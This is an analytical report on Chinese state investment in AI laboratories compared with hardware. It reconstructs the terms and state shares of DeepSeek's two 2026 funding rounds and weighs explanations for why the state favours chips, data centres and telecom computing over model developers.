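DeepSeek had never taken outside money before 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for everything. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) say DeepSeek turned to outside money because it was alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

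The first reports of DeepSeek's fundraising, in mid-April, put the company's value at $10 billion. By 6 May, reports put it at $45–50 billion and named the Big Fund as lead investor. On 19 May, Lazarus wrote that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, but two days later Cheng described the Big Fund as only being in talks.

The round closed in June with Liang, not the Big Fund, as lead investor, contrary to May reports that the state would lead it. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Jiang reported. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The state's money came from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which paid about 0.98 billion of the 51 billion yuan total, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The Big Fund was involved at most indirectly, through its third phase, which had supplied part of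 the AI fund's capital.

The state AI fund got better terms than anyone except Liang. The other outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, which holds the DeepSeek shares. These investors have no votes and cannot sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange sooner. The AI fund bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, can vote them and is free to sell, according to The Paypers.

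Company records from July make it possible to check the reported sums. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) gives the AI fund's stake as about 0.28% and the partnership's as about 8.52%. If both paid the same price per share:

0.98 billion yuan ÷ 0.28% = 350 billion yuan for the whole company

8.52% × 350 billion yuan = about 30 billion yuan from the partnership

Adding Liang's 20 billion and the AI fund's 1 billion gives the reported total of 51 billion. The implied valuation also falls within the range reported in the press, from just above 330 billion yuan in EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* to Jiang's 400 billion.

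The state contributed 0.98 billion of the round's 51 billion yuan, or about 2%. Excluding Liang's own money, its share was about 3%. The investment was also small for the AI fund, at less than 2% of its 60 billion yuan in capital. The fund can vote, but its 0.28% holding will not decide anything by itself.

### DeepSeek's second round

DeepSeek went back to investors within weeks. It set out in mid-July to raise 50 billion yuan, raised the target twice, to about 100 billion, and ended with about 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion), according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026). The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, and Yicai calls it the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. The two rounds together brought in about 156.5 billion yuan.

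Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors in its second funding round that it was suspending the deal, days before they expected to sign. It did so partly because Liang was annoyed by online posts about remarks he had made to investors during the first round. In August a new partnership was registered to hold the second-round investors' shares, and by late October the press had reported the details of the completed deal.

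The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which obtained those details, lists several of China's most powerful state-backed institutions as investors. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays the main figures. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, and about 19% of the two combined. People familiar with the deal attributed the doubling of the target to the rising price of Nvidia's advanced chips and fear that an AI bubble might burst. Both are reasons to raise money early, and the first suggests that DeepSeek will spend a good deal of it on computing power.

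Investors wanted to buy more of DeepSeek than it was willing to sell. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that the company screened the people and firms behind each fund and rejected at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. It gave first-round investors priority and would not negotiate terms. One would-be state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through the partnership structure. The state's 27% is therefore partly a result of what DeepSeek would accept, and some state bodies would have paid more.

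Liang kept control of DeepSeek after the second round. The new partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, and its 31 investors have no votes, according to 郑. Liang owns 99% of the company that acts as general partner. Its share of the partnership's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors came in, but a general partner's authority does not depend on how much it contributed.

### Did the state AI fund invest again?

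Eastmoney (东方财富网), citing The Information, reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund put in another 1 billion yuan in the second round. The fund is not among the partnership's 31 listed investors, whose stakes add up to 100%. The simplest explanation is that it again bought shares directly, and the company's registered capital supports this.

DeepSeek's registered capital, a nominal figure that rises whenever the company issues shares, went from 16.4475 million to 19.9187 million yuan in the second round. The partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for 3.4390 million of the 3.4712 million yuan increase. Somebody outside the partnership must have received the remaining 0.0322 million, which is about 0.16% of the company.

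What that remainder cost depends on how much the partnership paid for its own shares. Tencent reportedly put in 10 billion yuan, which bought 9.5653% of the partnership:

10 billion yuan ÷ 9.5653% = 104.5 billion yuan in the partnership

104.5 billion yuan × 0.0322 ÷ 3.4390 = 0.98 billion yuan for the remainder

The AI fund had paid the same sum in June. Adding it to the partnership's 104.5 billion gives 105.5 billion, the reported size of the round. The buyer was therefore very probably the AI fund, though the matching figures don't prove it.

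The fund's first stake shrank from 0.28% to about 0.23% as DeepSeek issued new shares. The second purchase would bring the fund's stake to about 0.39% and its total spending to about 2 billion yuan.

### A narrow and a broad count

China Mobile's 7.6522% share of the partnership comes to 8.0 billion yuan, about a fifth of the 37.8 billion yuan the company planned to spend on computing in 2026. China Telecom's 2.8696% share comes to 3.0 billion yuan.

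The percentages for several financial firms also convert to round numbers, which further supports the total. It is less clear that these firms' money belongs to the state. Citic Securities and CICC are listed brokerages with state shareholders. A fund linked to China Life's private equity arm also took part, and such funds usually manage other people's money alongside their sponsor's. The Information counts all three as state-owned investors. The table, calculated from 杨's percentages, lists their money separately from money that clearly belongs to the state.

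| Investor in DeepSeek's second round | Share of the partnership | Billions of yuan |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Apparently invested directly | 1.0 |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| **Narrow count** | | **12.0** |
| Citic Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| CICC, including a fund with the steelmaker Hegang | 1.91% | 2.0 |
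| **Broad count** | | **27.0** |

State-linked investors supplied 11% of the round on the narrow count and 26% on the broad count. The Information's figure is 27%, and the small difference may come from which investors are counted as state-linked. Including a fund linked to SMIC, which invested about 1.7 billion yuan, would bring the broad count to 27%.

Some state money could have reached DeepSeek indirectly. 杨 reports that certain industrial investors had to invest through a venture firm's fund. One such fund, run by the venture firm Monolith, invested 7.5 billion yuan, and its backers include 13 listed companies, among them the video site Bilibili and the mining group Zijin. If a government is a large shareholder in any of those companies, a stricter tracing of ownership would count part of that company's contribution as state money. But the broad count may be too high, since the brokerages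 also have private shareholders.

Citic Securities also has a commercial motive. DeepSeek has reportedly hired it to prepare a stock-market listing, and brokerages compete for that work. Its 8 billion yuan is state-affiliated on the broad definition, but Citic could easily have invested it even if the government had no wish to support DeepSeek.

State-linked investors own a small share of DeepSeek. On the broad count, they supplied about a quarter of the second round and hold about 4.7% of the company, including the stake the AI fund bought in June. On the narrow count, they hold about 2.2%. Only the AI fund's 0.39% carries votes, assuming the fund kept its first-round terms.

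### What the PitchBook figures count

The best-known evidence of a surge in state investment is a count of AI deals with government-linked investors, which Tng and George made for PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investment. The count rose from fewer than 10 deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, an increase Lazarus describes as roughly fifteenfold.

The figures count deals with state investors but leave out how much the state paid. A district fund's investment of a few million yuan in a start-up counts as one deal, as would a government fund's purchase of half of a large laboratory or the national AI fund's 2% of DeepSeek's first round. The figures also leave out AI deals without state investors, so they do not show how far the state's share of deals has risen.

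These figures also cover the whole AI industry. Given state investors' preference for semiconductors, many of the 140 deals must have gone to chip companies. There are so few frontier laboratories that at most a handful of the deals can have involved them. Most deals are also tiny by a laboratory's standards. The median Chinese AI deal was $7.4 million in 2026, according to Lazarus, and the median semiconductor deal was about $30 million.

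DeepSeek's second round, at $15.8 billion, was more than two thousand times the size of that median AI deal. It also exceeded the total value of Chinese AI deals in a typical year since 2024, which PitchBook puts at $10–11 billion. The round did more than any other event to change the state's position in the laboratories, but it would barely show in a chart of deal counts.

### Laboratories compared with hardware

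DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised 13 billion yuan of state money on the narrow count and 28 billion on the broad one. State-linked hardware spending for 2026 is estimated at 150–164 billion yuan, which covers the Big Fund's third phase and the three telecom operators. The narrow count is more comparable with this estimate because both cover one central government fund and the operators.

The figures for 2025 are less complete. China Mobile and China Telecom invested about 17 billion yuan in computing in the first half of the year, an estimate calculated from their 2026 growth. Among the laboratories, amounts are known only for investments in Z.ai.

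| Billions of yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund's third phase, if it invests evenly over five years | 69 | 69 |
| Telecom operators' computing investment | At least 17 | 81–95 |
| State equity in laboratories, narrow count | 1–3 (Z.ai) | 13 (DeepSeek) |
| Yuan for hardware per yuan for laboratories | At least 28 | About 12 |

State investors put at least 28 times as much into hardware as into laboratories in 2025, and about 12 times as much in 2026. The 2025 ratio could be lower if they bought stakes in other laboratories for undisclosed amounts. The 2026 ratio includes an uncertain 69 billion from the Big Fund, but the telecom operators' investment in computing that year was by itself six to seven times the narrow count for laboratories.

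The gap is smaller under more generous assumptions. If the broad count is right for DeepSeek, and the state supplied all 5 billion yuan of StepFun's January round and 27% of everything Moonshot had raised by May (about 7 billion yuan), state equity in laboratories would total 40 billion yuan. Hardware spending would still be about four times as large. This comparison makes the gap look smaller because it uses a broad count of laboratory funding but a narrow estimate of hardware spending.

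The ratio fell because investment in laboratories grew from a very low base, but hardware spending rose by more in absolute terms. China Mobile and China Telecom increased their computing investment by about 14 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with the 13 billion yuan that they and the national AI fund put into DeepSeek across both rounds.

State investment in laboratories and state funding for hardware also overlap. If DeepSeek uses a state investor's cash to rent processors from a state-owned data centre, the same money first counts as equity in a laboratory and then helps pay for hardware.

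Nearly all of the measured change comes from DeepSeek's second round. Without it, the narrow count for 2026 would be 1 billion yuan plus whatever state investors paid for their shares in StepFun and Moonshot.

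## Why the state funds computing more readily than model developers

State-linked investors put about 12 yuan into hardware for every yuan they put into laboratories in 2026, and at least 28 in 2025. Some of that gap exists because laboratories need less money than hardware. At the rates they reported for 2025, Z.ai was spending about 4.5 billion yuan a year and MiniMax about 3 billion. At the average of those two rates, five laboratories would have spent about 19 billion yuan. If the state had covered all of that, its hardware spending of at least 86 billion yuan would still have been more than four times as large.

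But the state's known contribution to laboratories that year was only 1–3 billion yuan, so most of the possible 19 billion came from elsewhere. Analysts and economists have suggested several reasons why the state funds computing more readily than model developers. These reasons can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about where and when the state will spend.

### A bottleneck that money can reach

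Kaidi Gao, an analyst at PitchBook, told Lazarus that the Chinese state knows it cannot match Nvidia and the other AI giants. Gao said it can still put capital into the "most readily addressable sectors", including semiconductors, computing infrastructure and hardware. According to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*, a January 2026 research note by the state-backed investment bank CICC attributed the emphasis on chips to a shortage of computing power resulting from China's restricted access to advanced ones.

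CICC added that state and private investors seek different returns, over different periods and in different sectors. By its figures, American venture capital put $175 billion into AI in 2025, nearly 30 times the $6 billion in China. Because private capital is so scarce in China, the state's preferences have more influence on where AI investment goes overall.

Gao's argument holds only if hardware is the constraint and state money can relieve it. "Addressable" plausibly means that hardware companies can put the money to use; it can hardly mean easy, given how far Chinese firms still have to go in advanced chips. A toolmaker can spend the money on another production line, but a laboratory with more cash still can't buy chips that no one is allowed to sell to it.

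If this is right, state spending should rise when export controls tighten, and it should go to the products they cut off. The timing only partly fits. The government launched the Big Fund in 2014, eight years before the present controls began. Wang links its second phase to excitement over AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and its third to the release of ChatGPT. The National AI Industry Investment Fund fits better, since two ministries created it days after the United States tightened the controls in January 2025. The Big Fund's recent move towards toolmakers, memory stacking and AI processors also fits, so export controls seem to have redirected an existing programme.

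Data centres are harder to explain this way. Wang reports that developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the facilities have since stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and more than 100 projects have been scrapped. A data centre without advanced chips or customers does not ease a chip shortage, so local governments must have had other reasons to want these projects.

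### Hardware that serves every developer

A government that pays for a data centre doesn't have to guess which laboratory will succeed, because any of them can rent it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and S. Alex Yang, who studies operations at London Business School, have a broader theory of this kind of support, in which they compare the Chinese government to a platform company. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Zhang gives the example of Uber, which owns no cars and creates value by bringing drivers and passengers together. She points out that most companies in China's fastest-growing industries are private and that the state's shareholdings in them are small. The government mainly attracts firms from every stage of a supply chain and has them compete.

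Zhang calls this "platform state capitalism" in an essay for The Wire China, written while the national AI fund was still negotiating with DeepSeek. The government draws firms in with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and then restricts their ability to leave. Buying shares in a laboratory is another way to manage the system. DeepSeek's models complement Chinese chips because developers have more reason to buy Huawei's Ascend processors when the models run well on them. Zhang argues that the AI fund shares the Big Fund's aim of self-sufficiency. Alibaba has reportedly done something similar as a commercial investor, backing Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai partly with cloud credits that tie them to its own data centres.

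The theory explains both the small stakes and the heavy hardware spending. A platform owner should also spread its investments across rivals, and state investors have done so. China Mobile has backed both Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Pudong Venture Capital has backed both Z.ai and StepFun. Lazarus instead sees the large funding rounds as support for companies the government has chosen as national champions. But the state has stakes in at least four competing laboratories, so it has hardly settled on a winner. The spread may also be unplanned, with several governments and state companies each making their own choice.

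There is less evidence that the state uses its shares to steer laboratories towards Chinese chips. Zhang's example is DeepSeek's V4 models, which have reportedly been adapted to Ascend processors. That work came before the AI fund had bought any shares, so the investment can't have caused it, although DeepSeek may have expected to benefit from it. The second round provides some further evidence, as The Information reported that its investors included the memory maker CXMT and the foundry SMIC, both of which the Big Fund had financed. Chip suppliers have an obvious interest in a large model developer. But so many other companies joined the round, including a carmaker and an appliance maker, that it may just have been a popular deal.

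The argument about not picking winners also explains funding for data centres better than funding for chips. The Big Fund routinely picks winners, as its large investment in SMIC shows. Officials may still feel more confident judging a foundry, whose output they can test, than judging a laboratory's next model.

A harder problem for Zhang's theory is that almost any investment would fit it. A large stake in DeepSeek would have looked like platform management, just as a small one does. The theory would be weakened if state funds repeatedly asked for nothing in return for backing laboratories that relied on foreign chips, but the contracts that could show this are not public. Yang and Zhang accept that the Chinese approach risks misguided investment, chronic overcapacity and widespread inefficiency.

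### What an official can show for the money

Local officials in China change posts every three to five years, and Wang argues that this shapes what guidance funds invest in. The funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but the officials who influence them need measurable progress before their next review, so the effective horizon is often three to five years. Many officials also insist on local reinvestment, known as *fantou*.

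A data centre or a factory suits an official in this position because construction counts towards local investment almost at once, the building can't move to another city, and whoever runs it may pay local taxes. A training run produces a file, which people anywhere can download if the laboratory publishes the model, as DeepSeek does.

Physical assets also protect investors. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Under such a clause, investors can recover only what the company or its founder can pay, which favours manufacturers with machines to sell over laboratories that rent their computing.

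This account predicts that local funds will favour manufacturers, companies with substantial capital and projects close to home. National funds should show this preference less, because their managers don't depend on one city's results. The rush to build data centres fits the account. StepFun fits less well, because city and district funds invested in it although it is a software company. Most of those funds were from Shanghai, where StepFun is based, which is consistent with the preference for local projects. By January 2026, officials may also have been able to present an investment in a well-known laboratory to their superiors as an achievement.

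### The precedent of solar panels and electric cars

China has used state capital to build manufacturing industries before, and Wang expects AI to follow the same course. Beijing names a priority sector, local governments and private investors rush in, far too many companies enter, and prices collapse. Most of the companies fail, and the survivors make products cheap enough to export. Some 500 electric-vehicle ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. By 2025 one of the survivors, BYD, was selling about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

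Officials who know this method should be drawn to factory-made AI products, even those that have nothing to do with the chip shortage. Humanoid robots are a useful test. The industry ministry named them a priority in November 2023, and provinces and cities soon set up funds for them. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups working on robots and other embodied AI raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds. That sum includes private money, so it isn't directly comparable with the state's 1–3 billion for laboratories. Robots are not a scarce input for training language models, yet state investors bought into robot makers such as Unitree. A habit of building up manufacturing would explain those investments, as would officials' liking for visible projects, but a shortage of chips would not.

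Language models then went through much the same cycle. China had at least 130 of them by mid-2023. Wang writes that the resulting price war cut the price of using models through an online interface by more than 90%, and that many developers changed business or closed. The state's method evidently extends beyond manufacturing. The funding differed, however, because many of the entrants were established technology groups with their own money, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

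### Laboratories that had other money

The laboratories may be partly responsible for the gap. Lazarus notes that Liang Wenfeng spent years refusing outside investment in DeepSeek, which he could do because his hedge fund financed it. Moonshot had funding from Alibaba and Tencent. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues (2024) in which other firms often resisted state-linked investors because these tend to interfere in management.

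On this view, state money should reach laboratories once private money runs short or a founder changes their mind. Private money did run short. Wang reports that the share of Chinese venture deal value involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of China's venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

State-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds in 2024, which makes it harder to distinguish state from private backing. A private venture firm that invested in a laboratory in 2025 could well have been using mostly public money, which the count of 1–3 billion yuan would not include.

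### What government venture funds bought

The most detailed data on government venture capital come from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which combines two commercial databases with China's company registration records. The study traces government money through intermediate funds to the companies that ultimately received it, then compares these companies with those that private funds backed between 2000 and 2023.

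Their definition of an AI firm is very broad. It covers any company whose registered business description contains one of a list of keywords, which includes "artificial intelligence" and "deep learning" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies qualify, which could include factory automation suppliers and small data-processing businesses. Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of these firms (0.7%), an average of about $19 million per firm.

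Even on this definition, AI made up 23% of the money government funds invested, compared with 21% for private funds. The two groups also shared four of their five largest sectors, including software services and the manufacture of computers, chips and electronics. Officials' preference for hardware probably doesn't fully explain the government funds' choices, because private investors, who have no promotion to win, put their money into much the same industries.

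The two groups differed more clearly in location. Private funds clustered in the rich coastal regions, while government funds spread across the country and were over-represented in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI firms there. SCCEI attributes this partly to rules that make local funds invest locally. These rules matter for the laboratories because DeepSeek is in Hangzhou and the other independent laboratories are in Beijing and Shanghai. A fund in a poor inland province has no local frontier laboratory to invest in, but it can attract a data centre.

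Government funds also chose firms that had produced less software, on average a third as much as privately backed firms at the time of investment. The government-backed firms then grew faster, by about 500% up to the end of 2023. Their low starting point accounts for some of this. A firm that starts with one product reaches six by growing 500%, while a firm that starts with three only has to double its output. The privately backed firms still had the higher total in 2023. These counts also don't measure the quality of the software.

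Beraja and colleagues nevertheless take the growth as evidence that officials don't simply waste the money or give it to friends. They can't say how the funds found promising firms. They are also cautious about drawing policy lessons, because nobody has established that the innovation was worth its cost.

Of the 9,623 AI firms, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and the government invested first in about 71% of these. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. The effect was stronger for firms with little software, about which investors had less other information. Private investors therefore seem to treat the government's choice as information about the company, or about the policies that will affect it.

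DeepSeek and Moonshot reversed that order. Private owners and technology groups paid for their early growth, and the state bought in once they were famous. This supports the view that laboratories needed the state less than most young AI companies, which were short of both money and reputation. The study can't test this view directly because its data end in 2023, the year DeepSeek and StepFun were founded. It describes how the state treats AI firms in general and contains almost nothing about frontier laboratories.

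### The tilt to manufacturing and the Budget Law

Cheng and colleagues use newer data covering 415,662 venture investments up to the end of 2024, and they do find that government investors prefer manufacturing. Government and private investors mostly chose the same industries, but manufacturing made up a larger share of the government's deals. Government investors also preferred older companies with more registered capital.

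The economists suggest that public investors are more afraid of losses. Older and larger firms tend to have settled operations and more collateral, and officials can point sooner to the jobs and output they produce. This agrees with Wang's interviews, but it is an interpretation, because the data record only what the funds bought.

Together, the two studies describe a typical recipient of government investment that is very unlike a frontier laboratory. It is relatively old and well capitalised, has produced little software, and is more likely than a company chosen by a private fund to be a manufacturer. DeepSeek was three years old in 2026. Its registered capital before the second round was 16.4 million yuan, although investors valued the company at hundreds of billions. A fund manager who screened companies by age and registered capital would have rejected it.

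Cheng and colleagues' finding that the Budget Law reform pushed subsidy-dependent cities into venture investing comes from a comparison of cities before and after the change. In simplified form, their model is:

log of expected government investments = city effect + year effect + β × log of earlier subsidy intensity × after-reform indicator + controls

Subsidy intensity is a city's subsidies to industrial firms in 2011–2013 relative to its GDP. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes national trends. β measures how much more the subsidy-dependent cities increased their investing after the reform. The estimate of 0.38 means that a city with 10% higher subsidy intensity made about 3.7% more government venture investments than it otherwise would have. Cities with high and low subsidies followed similar paths before 2014, which makes a causal interpretation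 more credible.

The reform explains why local governments now buy shares, but it does much less to explain why they prefer hardware, because manufacturing deals increased only marginally more than services deals. If anything, the reform should have helped laboratories, because a city can buy equity in them even where it can't subsidise them. The reform's effect was nearly twice as large for deals made jointly with private investors, and StepFun's January round was a deal of that kind.

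The amended law lets local governments borrow for capital spending in the public interest, but not for running costs such as rented computing. A city may therefore find it easier to justify borrowing for a data centre than for a laboratory's cloud bill, provided the data centre counts as being in the public interest.

### What DeepSeek's rounds reveal

DeepSeek comes closest to a natural experiment. Between 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the chip shortage continued, officials still changed posts every few years, and China's past experience with solar panels was the same. But Liang became willing to sell shares, and within months state-linked investors had put in 13 billion yuan, or 28 billion on the broad count.

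State investors would have put more into DeepSeek. The national AI fund had intended to lead the first round but invested far less, about $150 million, TechCentral.ie reported. In the second round, DeepSeek turned some investors away. If the state had supplied all the money in both rounds except Liang's own 20 billion yuan, its 136.5 billion would have come close to the 150–164 billion estimated for hardware. Nobody has reported an offer on that scale, but the comparison suggests how much the 12-to-1 ratio depends on one founder's choices.

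The experiment is imperfect because the state's interest in investing had also changed. The national AI fund did not exist before 2025, and DeepSeek was little known outside the industry until its models drew worldwide attention that January. Liang's earlier refusals don't prove that the state was offering anything at the time. In 2023, a government fund might have had no interest in a research team inside a hedge fund.

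The terms also suggest that officials' impatience is not the whole explanation. Most state-linked investors in the second round accepted stakes without voting rights, even though Fortune had reported that DeepSeek's managers were telling potential investors they would put research ahead of short-term commercial returns. But the largest state-linked investors were national companies and financial institutions, while Wang's argument is mainly about local officials, so DeepSeek's rounds do not refute it for cities and provinces.

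Not every laboratory shared Liang's reluctance. Z.ai and StepFun took state money before DeepSeek did, and Z.ai's losses gave it a strong reason to want more.

### Other governments

Other governments have also funded computing, but many fund models alongside it. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national programmes outside the two leading countries, reports that governments are building supercomputing facilities in India, Brazil and Israel, and that the European Union is widening access to shared machines through its EuroHPC programme. In 2024, India's government put the equivalent of $1.2 billion into its national AI programme, which also developed a language model, BharatGen.

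Brazil committed $4.2 billion to AI, including $200 million, or about 5%, for a national language model. The remaining 95% is not all for hardware, so the figures aren't directly comparable with China's. Bulgaria's government gave $100 million to BgGPT, a model built at a research institute, according to the survey. These governments wanted models in their own languages and had few companies likely to build them. China had dozens of developers by 2023, so it had less reason to pay for a public model.

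The United States is a closer parallel, because it has strong private laboratories. Its government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. By June 2026 it also owned shares in mining and quantum computing companies, often in exchange for federal money that had originally carried no such condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Proposals for government stakes in the laboratories came later. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months. That same month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares.

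In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks about the US government taking a 5% stake in OpenAI. The CHIPS Act allowed the government to take shares in Intel, but a deal with laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress. OpenAI would also give the shares away so that the public could benefit from AI's profits, whereas China's AI fund paid DeepSeek for its stake. The talks are therefore weak evidence about whether Washington would finance a laboratory.

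The US government bought into chip companies before it discussed doing the same with model laboratories, even though it faces no restrictions on buying Nvidia's processors and has no *fantou* (local reinvestment) rules. Conditions specific to China therefore can't be necessary for a government to fund hardware first. Both governments worried about relying on foreign chip production, and the leading laboratories in both countries had already raised private money.

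### Which explanations hold up

The three telecom operators account for more than half of the hardware estimate for 2026, and their spending is the easiest to explain. They buy servers because they sell computing services, and their older mobile network business needs less investment than it used to. The state has long owned all three operators but has never owned a frontier laboratory, so it would spend much more on computing than on model developers even if officials had no preference between chips and models.

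For the rest of the money, the best-supported explanation for the state's low share before 2026 is that the laboratories could raise funds elsewhere. This accounts for DeepSeek's timing and for the private investors who reached Moonshot first, but it fits Z.ai and StepFun poorly. The chip shortage explains the Big Fund's recent purchases and the timing of the national AI fund, but export controls cannot have been the original reason for the Big Fund, which predates them.

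The state's wish to avoid picking winners could explain why it funds data centres, but not why it funds chip factories. Zhang's broader theory fits the state's small, scattered stakes in laboratories, but so does the simpler explanation that each state investor followed its own interests. The terms of the AI fund's agreement with DeepSeek, especially any commitment to use Chinese chips, would help to decide between these two explanations.

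Officials' career incentives and the state's experience with manufacturing are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict the factories, robots and excess data centres that appeared. Researchers could separate them by comparing the same city's investments early and late in an official's posting. If career incentives matter, money should move towards quick, visible projects as the official's next review approaches. If the state is repeating a habit it learned from solar panel manufacturing, the timing of reviews would not affect investment.

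## The view that state-funded hardware gives the laboratories a base to scale from

A laboratory can rent a chip by the hour because somebody else has already paid for the chipmaking tools, the foundry, the memory plant and the data centre. Such investments take years to earn a profit, and many never do. In the optimistic view of China's funding pattern, the state pays for these slow investments, the extra capacity lowers the price of compute, and the laboratories grow by using it. If so, it matters little that state investors put much less money into the laboratories themselves.

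The first step of this argument is convincing because no independent laboratory could have paid for a chip industry and also trained frontier models. DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 raised about 156.5 billion yuan, less than half the registered capital of the Big Fund's third phase. Export controls make domestic chips more important. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its entity list in January 2025, which ended the company's legal access to Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). Z.ai can still buy AI processors legally only because Chinese companies make them.

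### Bad investments and good industries

Wang argues that Chinese industrial policy in general wastes capital and builds strong industries at the same time. She notes that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, and that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to release language models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". But she thinks investors' losses are the wrong way to judge the policy. The price wars that ruin most companies in a favoured sector also force the rest to improve their products quickly and give them a dense network of suppliers. That is how the surviving electric-car makers got their costs low enough to beat foreign rivals.

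She sees the start of the same pattern in AI. As prices collapsed, customers of China's public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models.

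Wang's claim is about the AI industry as a whole, so applying it to the laboratories takes a further step. The car companies that survived had received subsidies and tax breaks themselves, whereas most state money for AI goes to chipmakers and data-centre operators, and the laboratories are their potential customers. A closer comparison would be a glut of batteries, which helps a carmaker only if the batteries fit its cars. Delay also reduces the benefit, because a cluster that waits two years for customers has lost about half of its useful life for frontier training.

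There is some evidence that compute is getting cheaper, but less evidence that state spending is the cause. When Chinese cloud companies cut their prices in June 2026, experts interviewed by Huanqiu, a state-run news site, credited technical advances. One of them, who runs a chip company, expected maturing domestic chips and shared scheduling of computers to reduce costs further. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) cites George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that a Chinese company can buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. Chen did not specify which chips he meant, and the price of a chip is only part of the cost of using it. Weaker chips need more servers, electricity and engineering time to do the same work.

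### Compute vouchers

Compute vouchers are the most direct subsidy. A company normally pays its whole rental bill, then claims back the city's or district's share. Some schemes are much more generous than others.

| Scheme | Share of rent covered | Most a company can receive (yuan) | Total budget (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing E-Town district, 2026 | 30% | 20 million a year | 100 million a year |
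| Shanghai, compute vouchers | – | – | 1 billion a year |
| Shanghai, industrial AI models and agents, from July 2026 | – | 40 million | – |
| A city in southern China, training vouchers | – | 10 million a year | – |
| A provincial capital in the north-east | – | 1 million a year | – |
| Some of the largest Yangtze Delta cities | Up to 50% | – | – |

The E-Town terms come from the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's official guide for applicants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*. Shanghai's yearly budget is from GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026), and the cap for industrial AI is from Yicai Global (2026). The last three rows are from a survey by the state news magazine *Liaowang*, which found that companies in some places can combine vouchers from several levels of government.

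The E-Town scheme is generous to a start-up but almost irrelevant to a frontier laboratory, because it caps support at 20 million yuan. The district pays 30% of rent, so a company reaches the cap at about 67 million yuan of rent. A developer that trained one model for $6.7 million, or about 46 million yuan, would get back nearly 14 million yuan. Z.ai was spending about 2.6 billion yuan a year on compute for research and training in 2025. The voucher would cover less than 1% of that, and even the district's whole annual budget for the vouchers would cover only about 4%.

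Shanghai's billion yuan is a more substantial sum, nearly three-quarters of what Shanghai-based MiniMax was spending on research and training compute in 2025. But the city's many AI companies have to share it, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) directs the compute vouchers towards fields such as autonomous driving, robots, finance and health care. The same notice offers "model vouchers", which pay part of a company's bill for using someone else's model. These could help laboratories more than the compute vouchers do, because they bring in paying customers without the laboratories having to apply for anything.

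Both cities also refuse to subsidise compute rented from an affiliated company, which can exclude the suppliers a laboratory is most likely to use. Beijing's municipal conditions for applicants bar any direct or indirect shareholding between the laboratory and the supplier. Moonshot is based in Beijing, and Alibaba and China Mobile both own shares in it, so under those conditions it could not claim the city's voucher for chips rented from either of them. State investment can therefore make a laboratory ineligible for a subsidy on compute rented from the investor.

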